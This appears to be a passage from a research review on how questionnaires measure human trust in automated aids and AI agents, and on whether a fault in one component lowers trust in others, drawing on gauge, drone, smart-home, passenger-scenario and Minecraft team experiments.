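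When the researchers gave students a third task, trust in the aid rose on the Jian scale but stayed level on the other. In another experiment, a harder joystick task lowered trust on both scales, although the aid's reliability was still 70%. The students were asked to rate the aid, but their ratings fell because a different task became harder, and a well-confirmed factor structure does not prevent this.

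The three factors in the Chancey scale are more meaningful than a split by the items' tone, but they distinguish reasons for trusting the automation, not which part of the system the operator trusts. An operator could give a performance item a low rating because of the planner or the radio, and the item would load on the performance factor either way.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a scale measures what its developers intended. To assess it, researchers check whether a trust scale's scores correlate with related measures (convergent validity), correlate only weakly with measures of different things (discriminant validity) and predict what trust should predict, such as use of the machine. They also make the machine more or less trustworthy and check whether the scores change.

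Researchers usually test discriminant validity between perceived qualities, although the test also seems suited to separating objects of trust. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), for example, participants rated the benevolence and integrity of an AI that the items mentioned by name. The two qualities correlated at 0.966, above the benchmarks calculated from how strongly each was linked to its own items (0.814 and 0.899), so the researchers dropped the distinction. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* also tested discriminant validity and found that trust in a particular driving situation was separable from general trust in automation. Neither test compared trust in one part of a machine with trust in another.

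*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* makes the fullest case that the Jian scale is valid for AI. Melanie McGrath and three colleagues ran four online studies for the paper in 2023. Each participant lived in the United States and read one short scenario about an AI they had supposedly used. In the first study, 270 people read about an AI that had performed well or badly, which was either a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical diagnosis app. In the second, another 270 read about an AI that had acted with high or low integrity, and a flight-booking app replaced the medical one.

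The third and fourth studies, with 182 and 180 people, used only the phone-plan assistant. Half of the participants completed the full scale and half completed a new three-item short form. On the short form, respondents rate how confident they are in "the AI assistant", how reliable it is and how far they can trust it. The table gives the average scores out of 7.

| Study | Quality varied | AI in the scenario | Scale | Low version | High version |
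|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performance | Self-driving car | Full | 2.95 | 4.55 |
| 1 | Performance | Phone-plan assistant | Full | 3.38 | 5.03 |
| 1 | Performance | Medical diagnosis app | Full | 2.66 | 4.66 |
| 2 | Integrity | Self-driving car | Full | 3.03 | 4.78 |
| 2 | Integrity | Phone-plan assistant | Full | 2.83 | 5.09 |
| 2 | Integrity | Flight-booking app | Full | 3.18 | 4.83 |
| 3 | Performance | Phone-plan assistant | Full | 3.45 | 5.05 |
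| 3 | Performance | Phone-plan assistant | Short | 2.66 | 5.22 |
| 4 | Integrity | Phone-plan assistant | Full | 3.19 | 4.79 |
| 4 | Integrity | Phone-plan assistant | Short | 2.92 | 5.30 |

All ten differences are large and statistically significant. Alpha was 0.94 or 0.95 for the full scale and 0.97 for the short form, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between its three items. By Razin and Feigh's standard, these items are nearly redundant.

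The evidence for convergent validity was mixed. Scores correlated with a tendency to trust machines, but in the first study only when the AI had performed well. They mostly did not correlate with a general tendency to trust other people.

Trust scores strongly predicted intentions to use the AI. Together with demographics, general tendencies to trust and the version of the scenario, they accounted for at least 70% of the variance in intentions in every analysis. This is only weak evidence of what respondents trusted, because the questions about intentions also mentioned "the system", as in "I would follow the system's recommendation". A respondent who took "the system" to mean the whole website in one questionnaire would probably read it the same way in the other, so the scores would correlate even then.

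The factor analyses again separated negative items from positive ones. The researchers acknowledge that this may be an artefact of reverse scoring. Their confirmatory analysis compared two versions of the two-factor model that differed only in which factor included "I am wary of the system". It did not include a one-factor model.

### What "the system" was in the scenarios

In the phone-plan scenarios, the participant visits a comparison website called Cell Select and chats with its AI assistant. In the low-performance version, the participant had chosen the top plan on the assistant's list and then had poor reception and too little data for six months. The assistant made a bad recommendation, but the phone company was responsible for the poor reception.

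The low-integrity version makes the objects of trust even harder to separate. The assistant showed plans from companies that had paid for a higher place on the list, without disclosing this, and the best plans were on the second page. The participant could blame the assistant for its recommendations, the website's owners for selling places, or the screen for leaving out a "sponsored" label. The high-integrity version removes all three problems at once. The difference of 2.26 points in the second study therefore shows that people trusted the whole arrangement less when it misled them, but not which part they trusted less.

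The short form names "the AI assistant", which is clearer than "the system", but its items come from studies in which the assistant and the website changed together. The researchers chose the items by four statistics: an item's correlation with the rest of the scale, its effect on alpha, its effect on the average correlation between items, and its correlation with intentions to use the AI. None of these criteria selects for items about the assistant rather than the website. The last one selects items that predict intentions, so it is unsurprising that the short form predicts them.

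None of the three items on the short form asks about integrity, but scores still fell sharply when the assistant's integrity was low. People apparently gave lower reliability ratings to an assistant whose main fault was bias. In the same way, a fault in one part of a system may well lower ratings of another part.

The item analysis did identify one item that measures something about the respondent rather than the system. "I am familiar with the system" correlated with the total score at only 0.33 to 0.39, compared with 0.84 to 0.91 for "I can trust the system". It was also the weakest item in the Army analysis. The difference showed up in the correlations because a person's familiarity with a machine can vary separately from their opinion of it.

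### What respondents had in mind

Better evidence comes from people's explanations of their answers. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) asked 78 people to imagine a robot guiding them through an office building. The robot first detours into the wrong room. A fire then breaks out, and the robot beckons them away from a lit exit sign. Each person completed one of four questionnaires and could mark any item as not applicable to this robot or to robots in general.

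Two of the four questionnaires were halves of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. On the half about sincerity and ethics, people marked an average of 34% of items as not applicable to robots in general, compared with 7% on the half about capability and reliability. Nearly half of the people who saw the word "principled" thought it could not apply to any robot. Nobody marked any items as not applicable on the other two questionnaires, a scale of intentions to rely on the robot and Schaefer's 14-item scale.

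The researchers also asked people to explain their answers, and examined the explanations for the items on sincerity and ethics. Some people had redefined the words in these items to suit a machine. One said they could not see how the robot could be disingenuous, and people who reasoned this way often strongly agreed that it was genuine, which raised their trust scores. Others thought about the people behind the robot, and one wrote, "Robots are only as good as their creator." These explanations show that such interpretations occur, but only 21 people completed the items, too few to estimate reliably how common the interpretations are.

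A second study, with 126 people, tested whether inapplicable items distort the results. Some participants could mark items as not applicable, while others had to rate them all. Average scores hardly differed between the two groups. For the fire scenario, the average on the items about sincerity and ethics was 4.03 out of 7 in both. The averages were stable, but a researcher could not have told from them alone that some people were rating a programmer.

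The second study also included a scenario about a humanoid robot that breaks a promise during a computer game. People who read it marked an average of 4% of the sincerity and ethics items as not applicable to robots in general, compared with 19% among people who read about the fire. Both groups were judging robots in general, so their idea of what that meant must have depended on the robot they had read about. People may therefore interpret a scale's items differently when they rate a machine other than the one used to validate it.

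### Sensitivity to changes in trust

Researchers also compare questionnaires by how strongly ratings respond when trust changes. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (Nesset, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) used a COVID-19 triage scenario to compare two validated questionnaires, one of them the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, with a single question. All three were equally sensitive. The researchers suggest using a single question where a long form would be impractical, though their finding applies to scenarios with distinct breaks in trust. Almost any question about trust is likely to get a lower rating after an obvious error, so equal falls on three measures do not show that people were rating the same object on all three.

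*Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* extends this line of work to teams, where there are more things a person might trust. The same proceedings volume contains a corrigendum, which is worth checking before citing the paper's results.

Gutzwiller and colleagues tested the Jian scale for positive bias, which is a different weakness. Such a bias could raise ratings of both the planner and the radio. Correcting it would make the scores more accurate but would not show which one people had rated.

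### Whether a valid scale measures trust in the agent

In validation studies of the Jian scale, scores rise and fall with how well or how honestly something called "the system" behaves, and they predict whether people intend to use it. Concluding that the scores measure trust in the agent also requires evidence that respondents were rating the agent.

Part of that evidence would come from varying the agent and its surroundings separately. Suppose four groups of operators use the ground vehicle, each with a different combination of a good or bad planner and a prompt or late map. With the prompt map, average trust is 5.5 for the good planner and 3.5 for the bad one. With the late map, the averages are 4.0 and 2.0. Researchers who varied only the planner would find a two-point drop and report that the scale was sensitive to the agent's performance. They would miss the 1.5-point drop that a late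 map can cause on its own.

The researcher would also need the same people to rate more than one object, to see whether trust in the planner and trust in the radio are distinct. Comparing the two averages would require checking that the items work the same way for both objects, a property called measurement invariance. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports this check for nationality and gender, and a researcher could run the same kind of analysis across objects instead of groups of people.

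Even if the map caused the drop in ratings, the operators may have been rating the whole vehicle, including its map, or just the planner, which seemed to miss turns because the map was late. To find out which, the researcher could tell the operators that the map had been running twenty seconds late and ask them to rate the vehicle again. Operators who had been rating the planner should give a higher score, since it did not miss the turns, while those who had been rating the whole vehicle would have less reason to change their answer, because the map would still be late.

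## Experiments with several automated aids: trust in one part or in the whole

One way to make a trust score more specific is to name the part in the question. The operator of the ground vehicle could rate the planner, the radio and the map separately, and an operator with several vehicles could rate each vehicle. But a person's rating of one part can still depend on another part. Researchers have tested this by giving people several automated aids, making one of them unreliable and measuring trust in the rest.

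### What the two kinds of trust predict

Suppose two groups of operators each supervise two ground vehicles, A and B. Vehicle A always finds a usable route. Vehicle B also always finds one in the first group, but in the second group it succeeds only 70% of the time. Everyone then rates their trust in A. Because A performs identically in both groups, a lower average rating in the second group would be due to B's failures.

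If operators judge each vehicle by its own record (component-specific trust), the two groups will give A the same rating. If they treat the vehicles as one unit (system-wide trust), the second group will trust A less. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, count any contamination between components as system-wide trust, so the term covers both a slight loss of trust in A and a complete failure to tell the vehicles apart.

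A simple formula covers the cases in between:

P = (1 − w)r + wm

A person's estimate of one aid's reliability can be written as P = (1 − w)r + wm, where r is that aid's actual reliability, m is the average reliability of all the aids, and w is how far the person treats them as one unit, from 0 to 1. If aid A is 100% reliable and aid B is 70% reliable, m is 85%. An operator with a w of 0.5 would estimate A's reliability at 92.5% and B's at 77.5%, which ranks them correctly but underrates A.

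The formula is an illustration that the experimenters did not fit to data, but it implies that if people simply average, adding good aids should dilute the effect of a bad one. With seven perfect vehicles and one at 70%, m would be 96.25%, so even an operator with a w of 1 would underrate A by less than four points.

### Gauges with automated monitors

The earliest studies supported component-specific trust. Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant had three subsystems, one of which occasionally failed while the other two worked perfectly. Lopez and colleagues recount that trust in one subsystem could change while trust in the others stayed the same.

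In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people do a tracking task that simulated flying an uncrewed aircraft while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one perceived reliability for the whole system, rather than judge each aid independently.

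Later experimenters usually cite the two researchers' journal article, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), as the origin of the idea. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes its design. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition, and participants could agree with an aid or ignore it. One unreliable aid lowered trust in a perfectly reliable one. Rice and colleagues note that there were only two gauges, so the unreliable aid made up half of the system.

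Later experiments therefore used more gauges. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern. Another four-gauge experiment, which Rice and colleagues summarise, dropped the tracking task, so competition for attention from a second task cannot fully explain this pattern.

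Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used eight gauges, each with an automated aid. Seven of the aids were perfect, and the first was 70% reliable. For some participants it made only false alarms, reporting faults that did not exist, and for others it made only misses, staying silent about real ones. Both kinds of error affected how people treated the seven perfect aids, but false alarms reduced compliance with those aids' alerts and reliance on their silence more than misses did. One possible reason is that a false alarm interrupts people and makes them check a healthy gauge, while a miss may go unnoticed.

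The effect persisted with eight gauges instead of two, although simple averaging predicts a very small loss of trust with eight. Unless the loss was that small, people must have given the faulty aid more weight than the others. This would fit Muir and Moray's finding that trust tends to follow a system's worst behaviour.

### Uncrewed aircraft and swarms

A row of gauges is a weak test of whether people can tell agents apart, because the aids look alike and do the same job. Autonomous vehicles might seem more like individuals. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (2016), Walliser, de Visser and Shaw had participants supervise four simulated uncrewed aircraft, each with software that identified targets as enemy or friendly. When one aircraft was inaccurate and participants received information about performance, they rated the other three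 as less trustworthy, although these were always correct. They also checked the software's identifications more often, spent longer checking and made more mistakes themselves.

According to Lopez and colleagues, the performance information stopped participants from trusting all four aircraft equally, but did not stop the faulty one from lowering trust in the rest. In the formula, w was therefore between 0 and 1. Walliser and colleagues later returned to how common system-wide trust is, and how to mitigate it, in *Exploring system wide trust prevalence and mitigation strategies with multiple autonomous agents* (2023).

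Making the aircraft look different does not seem to be enough to make people trust each one separately. In a 2018 experiment by Kluck and colleagues, which Lopez and colleagues describe, half of the participants supervised four similar aircraft and half supervised four that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Both groups' ratings and compliance showed system-wide trust. Lopez and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the differences but still thought of each aircraft as "just another UAV".

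The most recent experiment of this kind is in Jackson's (2026) master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*. People monitored two drones flying to their goals while also managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. One drone was perfectly reliable, and the other was 60% or 90% reliable. The less reliable drone lowered people's trust in the perfectly reliable one and their use of it.

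Robotic swarms raise a different problem because the robots coordinate their behaviour with their nearest neighbours and so are not independent. In an online study, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) varied how degraded the robots in a swarm were (*The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*). Participants were less willing to rely on more degraded swarms, even after the researchers controlled for how well the swarms found targets. Participants also thought that degraded swarms were less cohesive and worse at avoiding obstacles, finding targets and exploring terrain.

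Capiola and colleagues present these results as support for system-wide trust, but they measured willingness to rely on the whole swarm, not on its healthy robots. A participant could have kept full confidence in the healthy robots and still doubted a swarm with fewer of them. The study is therefore good evidence that damage to some parts lowers trust in the whole, beyond what its effect on the swarm's results would explain, but weaker evidence that it lowers trust in the undamaged parts.

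### Passengers and hired cars

Other researchers have used short written scenarios instead of simulators. Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust in Aircraft*, asked 98 people from European countries to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped for no reason, and the pilot explained that the automation operating them had failed. Participants then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat's video monitor, on a scale from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust).

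People who read about the failure trusted the devices less on average than people who read about an uneventful flight. Trust in most of the working devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks, and the drops did not differ statistically significantly between devices (p = 0.066).

Rice and colleagues repeated the scenario with 94 people in the United States. They gave another 120 people a scenario about a hired car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. This second group rated their trust in the fuel light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes. In both studies, average trust was lower after the failure, and the size of the drop differed significantly between devices.

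These two statistical results do not establish that trust in the working devices fell. If trust in the masks dropped by four points and trust in the other four devices did not change, average trust across the five would still fall by 0.8, and the loss would still differ between devices. Rice and colleagues conclude from the averages for each device that the loss spread to the working devices, but they report no separate test for those devices. The European study is clearer on this point because trust fell more evenly across its devices.

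Rice and colleagues also looked for traits that predict who loses trust. They tested gender, age, income, flying experience and several others, but only "feelings of negativity when automated devices fail" predicted the loss. These feelings accounted for 21% of the variance in lost trust in the working devices on the aircraft, and 18% in the car. The researchers suggest that system-wide trust may be more emotional than cognitive. However, participants reported these feelings after reading about the failure and rating the devices, so their answers may partly describe their reaction to the story.

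The pattern seems to hold widely among people who read such scenarios. In *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation*, Winter, Rice and colleagues (2016) found it among 782 people in the United States and India, for both aircraft and hired cars, with some differences between the two countries.

Hypothetical scenarios cannot show what people would do. An airline passenger cannot switch off the autopilot, and a reader who distrusts the antilock brakes of an imaginary car does not have to decide whether to drive it. The scenarios also give no record of each device's reliability, so they cannot show that people ignore one. Without that information, people have most reason to draw on whatever else they know, and these readers knew only that something on the aircraft had gone wrong. Their loss of trust in the other devices is therefore less striking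 than Rice and colleagues consider it. In the gauge experiments, people had evidence about each aid and still let one aid affect how they treated another, which is harder to justify.

### Fighter pilots

Most of these participants were students or members of the public. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and four co-authors tested 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports the results. Each pilot flew six scenarios with four uncrewed aircraft, and in four of the scenarios one aircraft made errors. The pilots had to watch for errors, report odd behaviour and choose one aircraft to strike a ground target.

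The unreliable aircraft did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others. Giving the aircraft different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no detectable difference either. The study had 13 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to replicate the study.

If the finding holds, expertise may explain it, but the task may also have mattered. A pilot who must choose one aircraft out of four has a stronger reason to keep track of which one is bad than someone who watches eight gauges.

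How long people use the aids may also affect whether they trust each one separately. Lopez and colleagues note that only three studies of trust in multiple aids ran over several days, including Lee and Moray's two, and that these are among the few to find component-specific trust. They also suggest that people may form only system-wide trust when tasks are hard and time is short, because a heavy workload can make complete reliance on the automation seem like the only way to perform well enough.

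### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tried to make automated parts seem more like individuals by giving them voices. They had 82 students use a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms of a house, either by hand or by asking a voice assistant. Half of the students had one assistant for all four rooms, while the other half had a separate assistant for each room, with its own name and voice.

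The automation worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, it set the living-room lights correctly 60% of the time and the lights in the other rooms correctly every time. After each block, students rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted "the automation aid" to adjust the lighting in each room.

| Assistants | Room | Trust before | Trust after | Trials automated before | Trials automated after |
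|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 | 35% | 28% |
| One | Average of the other three | 46 | 65 | 34% | 51% |
| Four | Living room (faulty) | 45 | 24 | 35% | 22% |
| Four | Average of the other three | 45 | 42 | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room. With one voice, trust in the living room also fell, but trust in the other rooms rose. Lopez and colleagues conclude that one voice encouraged system-wide trust and four encouraged component-specific trust, since a fault in one room changed trust in the others only when the rooms shared a voice.

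Unlike the bad aids in the gauge experiments, which lowered trust in good aids, the faulty room raised trust in the good rooms when all the rooms shared one voice. In both groups, only the faulty room lost trust. The experiment therefore cannot show that separate voices prevent the usual spread of distrust. The four voices instead prevented a rise in trust in the other three rooms. Since those rooms never failed, the students with one voice ended up with more accurate trust in them.

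Trust in the reliable rooms started at about 45 although nothing had gone wrong, so Lopez and colleagues consider whether it rose simply because students learned that those rooms were reliable. They prefer their own reading because ratings of those rooms changed when only the living room's reliability changed. But the students had also seen 48 more trials, and no comparison group saw 60 trials without faults. Still, extra experience alone cannot explain why only the one-voice group raised its ratings, so the number of voices probably made some difference.

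In both groups combined, students automated the living room less after it became unreliable and the other rooms more. The number of voices did not significantly affect this, although the table shows that average use of automation in the other rooms rose by about 17 percentage points in the one-voice group and not at all in the four-voice group. With 41 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the test may have been too weak to detect an effect. The trust ratings and the record of use may therefore agree better than the significance tests suggest.

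The question's wording adds a complication, because the four-voice group was rating four agents while the one-voice group was rating one agent at four jobs. For example, "the automation aid" for the bedroom was a separate assistant with a name in the four-voice group, but in the one-voice group it was the same assistant that kept failing in the living room.

### Different patterns in different people

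So far, a faulty aid has lowered trust in its neighbours, left it alone or raised it, depending on the experiment. All three can also happen within one experiment. Chung and Yang had participants evaluate one agent in the presence of another in a team with several agents. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarises the three patterns that they found:

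- *Assimilation*: the rating of one agent moves towards the other, as system-wide trust predicts.
- *No bias*: each agent gets the rating that its own record deserves, as component-specific trust predicts.
- *Contrast*: the rating moves away from the other agent, so that a good agent looks better beside a bad one.

Assimilation was more common than contrast, but people varied a great deal.

A group average can suggest component-specific trust even when most operators don't show it. Suppose ten operators rate a sound vehicle that works beside a faulty one. Because of the faulty vehicle, six of them lower their rating by one point, two don't change it, and two raise it by three points. The average change is zero, so a researcher who looked only at the average would report component-specific trust, although only two of the ten operators showed it. The same could in principle be true of the finding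 that the 13 fighter pilots kept their trust in the sound aircraft, and of the flat ratings of the sound rooms in the four-voice group.

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, also hold that trust in AI varies between individuals and that it is specific to the agent. The second claim is compatible with spillover because, in the formula, anyone with a w above 0 and below 1 gives different agents different ratings, but one agent still affects their rating of another.

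### One AI with several tasks

Spillover can also occur inside a single agent. Many people now use the same AI for several tasks, although it may be much better at some than others. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with one simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to fix its accuracy on each task. In each of 30 trials, participants either accepted the AI's output or acted on their own, and the researchers tracked how accurate participants believed the AI to be.

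For every 10 points higher that participants rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Two people who finished grammar checking with estimates of 80% and 50% would therefore tend to begin travel planning with estimates 9 to 12 points apart, before seeing the AI plan anything.

Participants then revised these estimates slowly as they gained experience. The researchers compared participants with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose such a reasoner thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if it were based on ten earlier answers, eight of them correct. If the AI then gets five of its next ten answers right, the reasoner counts 13 correct answers out of 20 and lowers the estimate to 65%. Participants moved in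 the right direction but only about half as far, which in this example would leave them at 72.5%. A belief carried over from the previous task therefore affects what people do for longer.

Participants delegated mainly according to how accurate they believed the AI to be. Among those who thought it equally accurate, participants with more confidence in themselves delegated less.

Biswas and colleagues also describe spillover between separate systems. Richardson and colleagues found that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. In work by Manoli and colleagues, people who saw one AI behave harmfully came to distrust AI systems in general, and this spillover was stronger than the spillover from one person to other people. Participants may therefore arrive at an experiment already distrusting its automated aids because of their experience with other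 systems.

### When it is reasonable to generalise

If two parts of a system share a maker, software or maintenance, a fault in one is evidence about the other. Yet researchers often treat system-wide trust as a mistake. Winter and colleagues call it "to some extent, illogical" for passengers to assume that a failed device is related to the others. Biswas and colleagues expect rational users to reset their beliefs when they start a new task.

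Suppose the operator knows that one company made both ground vehicles, and thinks that the company is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 5% of a careful company's planners are faulty and 40% of a careless company's are, the chance that vehicle A has a faulty planner is 22.5%. Then vehicle B's planner turns out to be faulty. The chance that the company is careless rises to 89%, and the chance that A's planner is faulty rises to 36%, so an operator who now trusts A less is reasoning well.

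Now suppose the operator watches A find ten usable routes in a row. If a sound planner always succeeds and a faulty one succeeds 70% of the time, a faulty planner has only a 2.8% chance of doing this. The chance that A is faulty drops to 1.6%. An operator who knew nothing about B would put it at 0.8%. Learning that B was faulty therefore raised the estimate by almost 14 percentage points before the operator had seen A at work, but raises it by less than one point afterwards.

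By this standard, the airline passengers were not obviously wrong. They knew nothing about the flaps or the landing gear, which the same airline presumably maintained. Biswas and colleagues' participants also had some reason to carry their beliefs from one task to another, since the same AI did every task, though they should then have adjusted faster. Members of a swarm affect one another directly, so it can be sensible to distrust the whole swarm because some members are damaged. The gauge experiments are the clearest cases of error. Winter and colleagues report that in one of them, participants showed system-wide trust even after receiving accurate and detailed information about each aid's reliability.

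Rice and colleagues come close to this view when they discuss training. They doubt that trainers can easily remove people's dislike of failing machines. They want pilots to know which automated systems depend on each other and which work independently, so that a failure lowers trust only where it should.

A person may also have good reason to stop using every part of a system while still trusting some of them. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only when all of its subsystems work, so the operator should stop them all when one becomes unreliable. A log of the shutdown would look like evidence of system-wide trust, even if the operator still fully trusted the other subsystems.

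### What a rating of one agent can reflect

Even when a question names one agent, another agent can therefore affect the score. In Walliser and colleagues' experiment, participants rated individual aircraft, but the inaccurate one still lowered their ratings of the accurate ones.

An operator who gives vehicle A a low rating because vehicle B failed may trust A less, or may have read "vehicle A" loosely and rated the whole fleet. The rating measures trust in the agent named in the question only in the first case.

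People's behaviour with the reliable aid can help to separate these cases. Participants in Tunstall and colleagues' study complied less with the perfect aids, and Jackson's participants used the perfect drone less. Reading a question loosely would not cause that, so at least some of the distrust was probably real. Behaviour can also help to check for contrast effects. If people rated the reliable rooms of the smart home higher only because the living room was worse, they would have had no reason to automate those rooms more often.

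Repairing one part at a time may show what affects an operator's trust without showing what the operator trusts. If engineers replace B's planner, the operator's rating of A may rise by a point even though A has not changed. This would show that B had been lowering the rating, but the operator may have been rating A all along.

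## Separate ratings of the agent, the human teammates and the team

The operator of the ground vehicle might trust the vehicle, a teammate who drives a second vehicle and the whole team to different degrees. Researchers can measure this by asking the same question about each one and changing only the noun. Since every version of the question is about the same quality, a difference between two ratings probably comes from who or what is being rated.

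*Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams* (Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes trust in individual members, in pairs of members and in the whole team. A nurse might trust a doctor and an AI separately but doubt how well they work together. In a team of two people and two agents, each person could rate ten objects: the three other members, six pairs (three of which include the rater) and the team. Researchers have rarely measured trust in the whole team. Ulfert and colleagues' search returned 186 articles, but only four met their criteria for addressing mutual trust or trust in the whole team, and two of those were theoretical.

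### Two vehicles, three people and four questions

An experiment presented at the 2022 meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society closely resembles the ground vehicle example. Twenty-two teams of three ran reconnaissance missions in the video game Minecraft. Two operators, called Blue 1 and Blue 2, each controlled a vehicle, and a coordinator tracked the mission. The vehicles seemed to spot possible infantry and zoom in on them automatically, but experimenters secretly performed these functions.

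The missions had six phases of about 12 to 16 minutes. After each phase, the 44 operators rated the statement "I can rely on my team" on a seven-point scale, along with the same statement about their vehicle ("my RCV"), the other operator and the coordinator. In phase 3, one vehicle broke down and the other had to drive to it for a repair. In phase 6, one vehicle's view was limited to three blocks ahead, and the other had to lead it out. The table shows the average ratings of the vehicle and the team.

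| Operator | Object rated | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 | Phase 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue 1 | My vehicle | 6.23 | 6.14 | 4.95 | 5.73 | 6.18 | 5.91 |
| Blue 1 | My team | 6.50 | 6.55 | 6.50 | 6.45 | 6.45 | 6.73 |
| Blue 2 | My vehicle | 6.55 | 6.45 | 5.64 | 6.09 | 6.41 | 6.27 |
| Blue 2 | My team | 6.36 | 6.36 | 6.18 | 6.41 | 6.50 | 6.59 |

The operators' trust ratings of the vehicle, the team, the other operator and the coordinator clearly did not all reflect one general opinion. Between phases 2 and 3, the Blue 1 operators' trust in the vehicle fell by 1.19 points, but their trust in the team fell by only 0.05. For both groups combined, trust in the vehicle after phase 3 was significantly lower than trust in the team, the other operator or the coordinator, but it recovered by phase 5. Trust in the team did not change significantly over the six phases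 (p = 0.111).

Yet the four questions had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.928, which the researchers call excellent internal consistency. Four items with equal variance need an average correlation of about 0.76 to produce that alpha. Operators who gave one high rating presumably tended to give others, perhaps because they were enjoying the game or were generous raters. A high alpha therefore doesn't show that a scale's items are about the same object, since these four items each named a different one.

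Averaging the four ratings would have hidden the main result, even though a high alpha might seem to justify it. The Blue 1 operators' combined score would have fallen from 6.45 to 6.08 in phase 3. This would look like a slight drop in all four ratings, but most of the drop was in trust in the vehicle.

### Which vehicle, and which team

In 18 of the 22 teams, the vehicle that broke down in phase 3 belonged to Blue 2, but the Blue 1 operators gave their vehicles the lowest ratings. The researchers suggest that because Blue 1's vehicle usually had to go out of its way to help, Blue 1 may have come to see the vehicles in general as less reliable. The words "my RCV" seem to refer to a single vehicle, but some operators may have taken them to include both. Distrust may also have spread from the broken vehicle to the working one, as it did between automated aids in other experiments.

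In the other four teams, Blue 1's own vehicle presumably broke down, and these operators could account for much of the drop. The 22 Blue 1 operators' ratings fell by 26 points in total between phases 2 and 3, and four people going from 7 to 1 would account for 24. So at least one operator with a working vehicle must have given a lower rating, but the averages don't show how many did.

The researchers describe the loss of trust as confined to Blue 1, but the evidence for this is weak. The Blue 2 operators' trust in their vehicles also fell, by 0.81 points, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two roles in the pattern across phases and objects.

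The ratings are weak evidence about trust in an agent, whichever vehicle the operators had in mind. A breakdown and a loss of vision are faults in the machinery and sensors, not in the software's decisions. The study also had no working agent to test, because people performed its functions.

"My team" is also ambiguous. If operators thought of their team as the three people, a broken vehicle gave them no reason to trust the team less. The researchers acknowledge that operators may have seen themselves as supervising the vehicle rather than working alongside it. Their finding could therefore mean that operators keep trusting a team when one member fails, or only that they didn't count the vehicle as a member. Asking them who was in their team would have helped to decide between these explanations.

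### Less trust in the agent and in people

The Minecraft operators kept their trust in their human teammates when a machine failed. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) reports that some teams had less trust in both their human teammates and the machine. Each of the 22 teams had a navigator, a photographer and a "synthetic" pilot, who communicated by text chat and photographed targets from a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. The pilot was really a trained experimenter in another room who used a restricted vocabulary.

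The teams flew ten missions over two sessions, one or two weeks apart. At the end of each session, the navigator and photographer answered 25 questions, some about the pilot and some about each other. The researchers then sorted 20 of the teams into low, medium and high performers.

Several answers from people in low-performing teams suggest that they trusted their human teammate less. They agreed more strongly, for instance, that they wished they had a good way to keep an eye on that person (4.00 out of 5, compared with 2.50 in high-performing teams). McNeese and colleagues also conclude that low-performing teams trusted the pilot less, but they base this on a single item about whether people would tell the pilot about their own mistakes. The averages were 3.31, 4.35 and 3.79 for low, medium and high performers, and only the difference between low and medium was significant. The item may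 not measure trust in the agent, since someone might admit a mistake to a machine on the assumption that it can't think less of them.

The three groups did not differ significantly overall across the 25 questions (p = 0.715). Comparing the groups in pairs on each question allows 75 comparisons, of which about four would be significant by chance, and the researchers' test did not correct for this.

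Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't contradict the Minecraft result. The Minecraft researchers followed the same people before and after a fault, while McNeese and colleagues compared good teams with bad ones. A careless navigator would make a team perform badly and give the photographer a sound reason for distrust, even if no distrust spread from the agent to the navigator. McNeese and colleagues leave open whether low trust caused poor performance or the reverse.

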